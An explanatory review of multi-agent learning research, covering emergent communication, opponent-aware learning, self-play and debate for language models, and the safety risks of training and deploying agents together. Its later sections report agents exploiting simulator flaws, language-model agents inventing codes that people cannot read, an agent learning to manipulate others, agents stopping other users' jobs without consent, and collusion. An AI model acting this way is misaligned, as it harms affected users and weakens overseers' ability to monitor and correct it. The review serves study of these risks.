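Mordatch and Abbeel still have good reason to call the language "emergent", because they supplied no meanings, no examples of human language, no fixed roles of speaker and listener, and no rules for taking turns. Lazaridou and Baroni also use the word for symbols that start without meaning or rules of use. Under the stricter definition, which excludes anything a reward term encourages, the particular words were emergent, but their economy and informativeness were partly built in. Mordatch and Abbeel report that compositionality appeared in part because they explicitly encouraged small vocabularies. They also credit training in many kinds of world at once, since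 words learned in simple worlds became parts of sentences in harder ones.

Later work suggests that such help is generally necessary. Lazaridou and Baroni describe an experiment in which two networks learned to tell each other which of two photographs was the target. The photographs showed about 500 kinds of object, but the networks' symbols seem to have referred to shallow features such as brightness rather than to objects such as dogs or cars, because the networks communicated almost as well about pictures of random noise. In another experiment, the most frequent messages were the longest, the reverse of human languages, because the network had no incentive to keep messages short.

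The argument about endless pressure is weaker for cooperation, because cooperating agents have no reason to improve a shared code once it is good enough for the task. In Mordatch and Abbeel's worlds, the vocabulary grew early in training, then shrank and settled. OpenAI hoped that slowly making the world more complex would produce a richer language, but designers would have to write that curriculum.

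### Why listeners ignored speakers

The March experiment needed a differentiable world, which is rarely available. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) removed that requirement with MADDPG, the algorithm with a central critic. One of its tests was a very simple communication task. A listener sees three landmarks but does not know which is the target. A speaker, which cannot go to the target, sees its colour and only has to report it.

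Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at this. If the speaker sends the right symbol but the listener goes the wrong way, both lose reward, so training discourages the right symbol. The speaker's messages stay inconsistent, and the listener does better by ignoring them and moving to the middle of the landmarks. OpenAI found that the listener's weights on the messages often went to zero. After that, the messages had no effect, so the speaker could not learn which ones were useful. Forcing the listener to take account of the messages did not help, because the speaker still could not find out what to send.

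The problem gets worse with more agents. Lowe and colleagues prove this for a simple game in which every agent picks one of two actions and all must pick the same one. If the agents start by choosing at random, the chance that a single trial moves training in the right direction halves with each added agent.

Because MADDPG's critic receives every agent's actions, it has the information to attribute the loss to the listener's wrong move and not to the speaker's symbol. The agents' changing policies are also no longer a problem for the critic, because what happens next depends only on the current state of the world and the agents' actions. Listeners trained with MADDPG reached the target 84.0% of the time. With DDPG, the single-agent algorithm that MADDPG extends, they reached it 32.0% of the time, close to the roughly 33% expected from choosing one of the three landmarks at random.

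The method also worked in games that mixed cooperation and competition. In one, two agents had to reach one of two landmarks without revealing to an adversary which one was the target. They learned to cover both landmarks about 94% of the time. Researchers have since moved on to newer algorithms that often perform better, according to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), but they have widely adopted the central critic.

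The result is evidence both for and against Mordatch's broader argument. Agents can learn to coordinate without anyone specifying how, but in these experiments interaction alone made a trivial task almost unlearnable. The solution was to add information from outside the interaction during training.

### Allowing for another agent's learning

A shared reward also removes the hardest part of cooperation, that agents may gain by letting others down. Foerster, Chen and colleagues, including Mordatch, studied agents with separate rewards in the repeated prisoner's dilemma in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017). In each round, two players each lose 1 point if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it loses nothing and the other loses 3. Defecting is always better in a single round, but in a repeated game players can respond to earlier moves. Tit-for-tat, a well-known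 strategy, starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

An ordinary learner treats the other player as a fixed part of the environment. It adjusts its own parameters *θ*₁ to increase its expected return *V*₁(*θ*₁, *θ*₂), with *θ*₂ held constant. A learner with opponent-learning awareness, or LOLA, increases

*V*₁(*θ*₁, *θ*₂ + Δ*θ*₂)

where Δ*θ*₂ is the change that the other player is about to make in order to increase its own return. That change depends partly on *θ*₁, so the learner can choose behaviour that influences what the other player learns. If it punishes defection, for instance, the other player's next update will tend towards cooperation.

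Over 50 training runs with exactly calculated gradients, pairs of LOLA agents played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81.0% and lost an average of 1.06 points per round. Pairs of ordinary learners played it with a probability of 20.8% and lost 1.98 points, nearly as much as if they had always defected. When the agents had to estimate the gradients from play, LOLA did somewhat worse, at 66.4% and 1.17 points.

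These results required each agent to know the other's parameters. Foerster and colleagues relaxed this requirement in a game where two agents collect red and blue coins. Each agent has a colour and loses points when the other takes a coin of that colour. About 80% of the coins that agents took were their own colour when they had access to each other's parameters, compared with about 60% when they had to infer the parameters from behaviour. Ordinary learners took coins of either colour.

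LOLA's logic is also flawed, because it assumes that the other player is an ordinary learner. That assumption is false when two LOLA agents meet, which is when the method produces the most cooperation. *COLA* (2022), which proposes a corrected version, credits LOLA as one of the first general learning methods to discover tit-for-tat. It also reports earlier findings that LOLA agents can behave "arrogantly", as if they could shape the other's learning without having to adapt themselves.

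Foerster and colleagues checked whether their method would start an arms race. An agent could assume that its opponent uses LOLA and look one level further ahead, but doing so against a LOLA agent lowered both players' rewards. The researchers took this to suggest that two LOLA agents are in a stable equilibrium, at least among learning rules of this kind. Three months earlier, OpenAI had presented the lack of a stable equilibrium as an advantage, but a stable equilibrium is desirable when the aim is cooperation.

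### Language from action or from text?

The language experiment was a first step towards testing OpenAI's hypothesis that true language understanding comes from learning by acting in a world rather than from "spotting patterns in a huge corpus of text".

The reasoning goes back to *A Paradigm for Situated and Goal-Driven Language Learning* (2016), in which Gauthier and Mordatch define an agent as understanding language if it can use language to accomplish goals in its environment. They propose training a "child" agent alongside a "parent" that already speaks a language such as English and helps only when asked in that language, so the child would learn the language because it needed help.

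They also argued that the world must contain more than text. In their example, an agent carrying a box of eggs asks in writing whether there is a table nearby. There is, so it puts the box down, but the table is missing a leg, and the eggs slide off and break. The agent could have asked about the legs, but then it would also have to ask whether the table was solid or on fire. An image would show such details without the agent having to think to ask about them.

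The 2017 experiment departed from this plan by having agents invent their own language, which Gauthier and Mordatch had called a separate task from learning an existing one. OpenAI intended to connect the invented language to English afterwards by having the agents talk to English-speaking agents. In 2020, Lowe, Gupta and colleagues tested this order in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, using one game about describing abstract objects and another about picking an image from an English caption. Agents that first learned from examples of the target language and then practised with each other did better than agents that invented a language first.

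One reason is that inventing a language is hard, as MADDPG's listeners had already shown. The invented languages also differ from human ones, so agents have to unlearn them. Even when the researchers constructed ideal invented languages with the same structure as the target language, agents needed three times as many examples to learn the target. Practice between agents was still useful in the image game, where alternating it with human examples worked better than learning from the examples alone. The games were small and the agents had no prior training on large text collections, but the results are evidence against having agents invent a language as a way to learn English.

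Mordatch's own later papers start from models trained on text. In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (2021), Lu, Abbeel and colleagues, with Mordatch as last author, retrained only about 0.1% of the parameters of the language model GPT-2 for tasks such as classifying images and protein folds. It performed about as well as networks trained fully on those tasks. Some of that performance came from the network's design, since a version with random frozen parameters still recognised 91.7% of handwritten digits, but the text-trained version reached 98.0%. Patterns learned from text were useful well beyond text, although this is weak evidence about whether the model understood any of the text.

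Developers have since built agents on language models that write software, search the web and negotiate. By Gauthier and Mordatch's definition, an agent that accomplishes these tasks through language understands language, at least in those settings. OpenAI's post had compared text-trained systems to John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a person who answers questions in Chinese by following rules without knowing the language. Searle's objection concerns what happens inside the system, which a definition based on use leaves out. If one accepts his objection, the success of the 2017 agents does not show understanding either.

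The strong form of the hypothesis, that understanding would come from acting rather than from text, has therefore failed by its proponents' own standard. The narrower case for grounding has held up better. *PaLM-E* (Driess, Xia et al., 2023), which Mordatch also co-authored, accepts that training on text may produce representations that relate to the physical world, but argues that a robot also needs to connect them to its sensors. The model converts images and other sensor readings into the same kind of vectors that a language model uses for words, and inserts them into sentences. Training on robot tasks together with general language and image data worked better than training on the robot tasks alone, and the existing vision-language models tested could not solve the robot problems directly. This supports the point of the egg example. But the model learned language from text first and was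 grounded later, and no population of agents had to invent anything.

### Invented languages since 2025

Researchers still train agents to communicate from scratch, mostly to study how language arises. In *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025), agents that foraged for food together developed messages about where and when items had appeared out of the listener's sight. *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026) reports that compositional codes appeared reliably when four agents each had part of the information, but only sometimes with two. The difference remained after controlling for channel capacity and the timing of observations. This is some of the better evidence that structure can come from having several agents, not only from a penalty on vocabulary. How closely such codes resemble human language remains disputed, as *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious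 AI* (2026) notes.

The newest experiments start with agents that can already use English. *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) gave two language-model agents the task of treating a fictional alien. One could see the symptoms and the other had the instructions, which changed every round. Each character they sent took one second of the available time. The agents kept to English when they had 2,000 seconds, but when they had 150 and could confer freely between rounds, those built on the strongest models developed compact codes that people could not read. The codes were compositional, and the agents could understand combinations they had never used before. Weaker models did not invent such codes but could learn one by watching others use it.

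As in 2017, the agents became concise because the designers penalized talking. But these agents learned a human language from text before inventing their own, the reverse of the order OpenAI had planned.

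## What does the argument imply for the growth of capabilities and for safety?

Mordatch and his co-authors experimented with simulated wrestlers, hiders and seekers, but their argument is about what limits learning in general. If it holds for more capable systems, it affects how far those systems can improve and how well people can predict and control them. The 2017–2019 texts state some of these implications, and the rest are inferences from the experiments.

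### Three implications for capabilities

The argument implies that if agents set each other's tasks, what they learn is no longer limited by the tasks designers can think of.

New skills could also appear after learning seems to have stopped. This is an inference from hide-and-seek, where seekers began surfing on boxes long after ramp defence had looked like the last stage. The score would have been a poor guide to these changes, because the hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to lock the boxes. Baker and colleagues think this was probably because small teams had no time to lock them all. A developer who stops testing a system once its score levels off could therefore miss a later skill, though one game is not enough to establish how common such late discoveries are.

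Progress would also depend on the scale of training. Competition creates tasks that developers don't have to design, but agents need to play an enormous number of games to learn from them, as OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment showed. OpenAI's hardware took 34 hours to run the games needed for agents to learn ramp defence. If the argument is right, developers can partly replace the work of inventing tasks with computing power, provided the environment is rich enough.

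### Sutskever's forecast

Ilya Sutskever made a bolder version of the argument in *OpenAI Meta-Learning and Self-Play*, a 2018 lecture at MIT. He was OpenAI's research director and had co-written the 2017 competition paper. He said that self-play lets researchers "turn compute into data", and that this would matter more as processors got faster. His example was OpenAI's bot for the video game Dota 2, which in about five months went from random play to beating the world champion in the one-against-one version.

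In what he called a speculative digression, he then assumed that fully general intelligence will emerge in a society of agents with language, trade, politics and a justice system, and that the experience with Dota carries over. If so, the competence of agents in that society should rise very rapidly. He based the first assumption on human evolution, because he thought brains grew once people's survival depended more on their standing in the tribe than on predators. The second assumption is harder to accept. Dota has a clear winner and a simulator that can run as often as the hardware allows, and the five months presumably included engineers' improvements to the bot.

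Sutskever also said more about alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people want, than Mordatch's papers do. He admitted that it is hard to control which skills self-play produces, and said the biggest open question was how to get agents to go on to solve useful tasks set by people. He expected trained agents to eventually become "dramatically smarter than us". The remedy he described was for agents to learn their goals from human judgements. In one demonstration, people chose the better of two video clips about 500 times, and a simulated leg learned from their choices to do a backflip. Teaching one agent one goal is much easier than aligning a society of competing agents.

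When an audience member asked about language, Mordatch replied that simply scaling up existing language models would go "surprisingly far", a forecast that has proved more accurate than the digression.

### Debate between copies of a model

Language models get around handwritten tasks in a different way, by learning to predict text that people have already written. Mordatch later worked on whether interaction could improve them. With him as a co-author, Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, had copies of a ChatGPT model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. They called this a "society of minds" approach. With three copies and two rounds, accuracy was as follows:

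| Method | Arithmetic | Grade-school maths |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| One copy reviewing its own answer | 72.1% | 75.0% |
| Majority vote | 69.0% | 81.0% |
| Debate | 81.8% | 85.0% |

Sometimes every copy started with a wrong answer and the debate still reached the right one, which a vote cannot do. The copies tended to agree too readily, and prompts that made them less likely to change their answers led to longer debates and better results. But on the maths problems, voting alone produced half of the gain, and the other four points are about the size of the statistical error.

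Later work is less favourable to debate. *Debate or Vote* (2025) attributes most of debate's supposed gains to simple majority voting. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that debate beats voting only slightly on average, with many wins and losses cancelling out. Debate also leaves the models unchanged, so no curriculum can develop.

Du and colleagues had suggested using debates as training data. Subramaniam, Du and colleagues did this in *Multiagent Finetuning* (2025), with Mordatch as one of two supervising authors. They made several copies of one model, some to give first answers and others to criticise and revise them. The answer that won the final vote counted as correct. They trained each answering model on its own answers that matched the vote, and the critics on debates that ended at the winning answer, including some that had started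 from a wrong one. Training each copy on different data kept the copies different from one another.

On competition maths problems, the small model Phi-3 scored 58.8% after one round of this training and 66.0% after five. Mistral, another model, rose from 22.5% to 28.2%. A single model trained alone stopped improving after one round and then got worse, as its answers became too similar. This is evidence that interaction can delay a plateau, although five rounds are too few to show much about open-ended growth. The problems were also written by humans and came from the first three of five difficulty levels. The models' majority answer can be wrong, and training and running several models is expensive.

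### Self-play for language models

Other researchers have returned to competition. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on tic-tac-toe, a three-card poker game and a simple negotiation game. One model played both sides and received a reward only for the result. The average score of a Qwen model with four billion parameters on eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, without training on any benchmark problems.

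Training one model for both sides was unstable at first. Its reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing. The solution was to compare each result with what that side usually achieves. The training signal is

*A* = *R* − *b*

where *R* is the result and *b* is a running average for that role in that game. If the first player in tic-tac-toe averages 0.4 points and the second averages −0.4, a win worth 1 point counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second.

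The study also tested the claim that an equal opponent sets the right difficulty. A model trained against a fixed Gemini opponent went from winning no games to winning 62.5% of them, but its reasoning gains levelled off once it had found weaknesses to exploit. In self-play, the win rate stayed near 50% and the reasoning gains were larger.

Improving opponents do not explain the whole gain, though. A model that only imitated 25,000 games played by a larger model scored 39.7%, achieving more than half of the improvement. A model already trained in reasoning gained just 1.4 points. The experiments trained models of at most eight billion parameters for 400 steps. Tic-tac-toe and this form of poker also have known optimal strategies, so competition in these games cannot drive improvement indefinitely.

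In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model write short programming puzzles and solve them, while a Python program checked the answers. They defined the right difficulty precisely through the reward for proposing a puzzle. This reward is 1 − *r*, where *r* is the fraction of attempts in which the model solves the puzzle, except that it is zero when *r* is 0 or 1. The reward is therefore 7/8 for a puzzle that the model solves once in eight attempts, and zero for an impossible one.

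Models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points respectively on coding and maths tests, which fits the expectation that progress depends on scale. The "zero" refers only to the puzzles, because the models had already learned from large amounts of human text and code. The researchers also chose the three kinds of puzzle and the checker.

### Where frontier progress has come from

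Liu and colleagues attribute the reasoning breakthroughs of models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Like Zhao and colleagues, they complain that people still have to collect the problems, which is also Mordatch's first premise. Most of the published progress at the frontier has come from training on text followed by this kind of reinforcement learning. Training language-model agents against each other has remained mostly experimental. Developers do not publish enough about their methods to determine exactly how much each has contributed.

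Interaction plays a larger part once models are in use. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, note that many agents working together produced OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. But people posed that problem, and dividing up a hard task is different from agents making each other more capable. Dependence on scale doesn't favour the multi-agent argument either, because language models trained on text also depend on scale.

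### Safety concerns in the original papers

The 2017–2019 texts contain no developed safety argument. They do report three problems that matter for safety, mainly as practical difficulties for research.

Agents exploited flaws in the simulator. Some surfed on boxes, and some hiders left the arena altogether, shielding themselves with boxes as they went. Baker and colleagues called for ways to build environments that don't produce such unwanted behaviour. Exploiting flaws is harmless in a game but would be dangerous in an agent with access to real computer systems.

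They also wrote that judging progress by watching agents "will become intractable" as environments grow. Chess-style ratings don't solve this, because they measure whether an agent is winning more, not whether it has learned something new. Their proposed remedy was the transfer tests, but these check for abilities that researchers have thought of in advance, so they could easily miss an unexpected behavior like surfing.

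The third problem was interpreting invented languages. In March 2017, OpenAI expected this to become harder for people as the languages grew more complex, and it planned to automate the translation by connecting them to English. The GlossoGen experiment later produced unreadable codes, which justified the concern.

### Risks from training agents together

Training agents together can give them abilities or motives that nobody chose. Deploying them together can cause failures even if each agent is safe on its own and learns nothing new. The two risks need different evidence and remedies.

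Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, describe the training problem as a tension between creativity and control. They distinguish what the experimenter wants, what the algorithm rewards, and what the trained agents pursue. The reward in ordinary machine learning is usually a direct translation of the goal, but in open-ended search it is more like a guess about which conditions will produce something good. In hide-and-seek, for example, the researchers wanted human-relevant skills and rewarded agents for staying out of sight.

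Ecoffet and colleagues' main example of a gap between what a process rewards and what it produces is evolution, which rewarded survival and reproduction but produced humans, who use birth control. They do not think such gaps are always bad, because much of what people value, including justice and intellectual work, came from humans going beyond the imperative to reproduce. Someone who hopes that agents will outgrow their rewards therefore disagrees with a safety researcher who wants agents to keep to them. Ecoffet and colleagues leave open whether designers can control the outcome. Small changes at the start may have unpredictable effects, but there may also be regularities that designers can use.

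*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing that constraints that work early on may fail as a system's objectives change. Even *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), which favours the approach, warns that agents may exploit loopholes in their goals or pursue the wrong goal in new situations.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) applies the worry to Mordatch's work. It cites hide-and-seek as an example of agents driving each other to new abilities, and warns that the effect could "run rampant" once AI systems are in general use. It also cites an experiment in which an agent learned to manipulate others through a shared communication channel. Joel Leibo, the first author of the autocurricula manifesto, is one of the paper's co-authors.

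A runaway autocurriculum requires agents to keep learning from one another. A language model's parameters usually stay fixed while people use it, so either models would have to learn continually or developers would have to train each new model on encounters with rivals. In a 2019 talk, Mordatch paired interaction with optimization after deployment. That combination would make the risk more serious, although the talk's abstract does not discuss the risk.

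### Risks from deploying agents together

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence on deployment. It compared single Claude agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient.

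The agents had to choose between safety and savings because they could not achieve both. The test had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so treating just 27 and discharging the rest already cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. With the weaker Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about one point. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview instead had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Tests of a single agent therefore did not predict how a team would behave.

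Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program or to fix a harm they found. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher on safety than teams. Adjusting statistically for testing, discovering and fixing problems reduced that advantage to 4 points. This doesn't prove that diffusion of responsibility caused the gap, and the explanation fitted the recommender less well. Mutual review and group chat did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety and have the manager write a safety specification. The study covered only Claude models.

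Across 77 scenarios, Paliskara and colleagues compared one agent acting for all users with teams in which each user had a separate agent. In one setting, researchers' agents shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible value, against 64% for a single coordinator. Many agents in larger teams never acted. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or scaled down other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

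Teams sometimes did better with less communication. When agents had to book urgent patients at a full clinic, Opus 5 teams succeeded 81.0% of the time without direct messages and 69.5% with them. Both kinds of team could read shared patient notes. Neither this study nor the one on Claude teams involved training agents together, so they are evidence about deployment and not about autocurricula.

### Can interaction teach cooperation?

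The same pressure that produces competitive skills might also produce cooperation. Sutskever said in a talk that cooperation will be the winning strategy in a sufficiently open-ended game. That is too strong, because in a social dilemma each individual does better by not cooperating. Hammond and colleagues claim more cautiously that agents are more likely to learn to cooperate if their training rewards it. They suggest that designers could start with easy forms of cooperation and move on to harder ones, though designers would then be writing a curriculum again.

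Agents with opponent-learning awareness learned tit-for-tat in small games, which is some evidence that repeated interaction can produce cooperation. Results for language models are mixed. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes that followed populations of agents, each built on one of three models, over several generations. Cooperation among GPT-4 agents started at around 70% and declined, and among Gemini agents it was often below 60%. The third model did better, although all three had started with similar capabilities, so repeated interaction did not reliably produce cooperation. Cooperation between agents is also not always good for people. Hammond and colleagues count collusion, for example between trading agents in a market, as a failure.

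The evidence is stronger for norms that people write down. In the clinic, the agents got three rules from Paliskara and colleagues, not from one another. The rules were to insist on same-day visits for urgent patients, act on information from other callers, and book before ending the call. With them, success for Opus 5 teams rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single coordinator's 84.3%.
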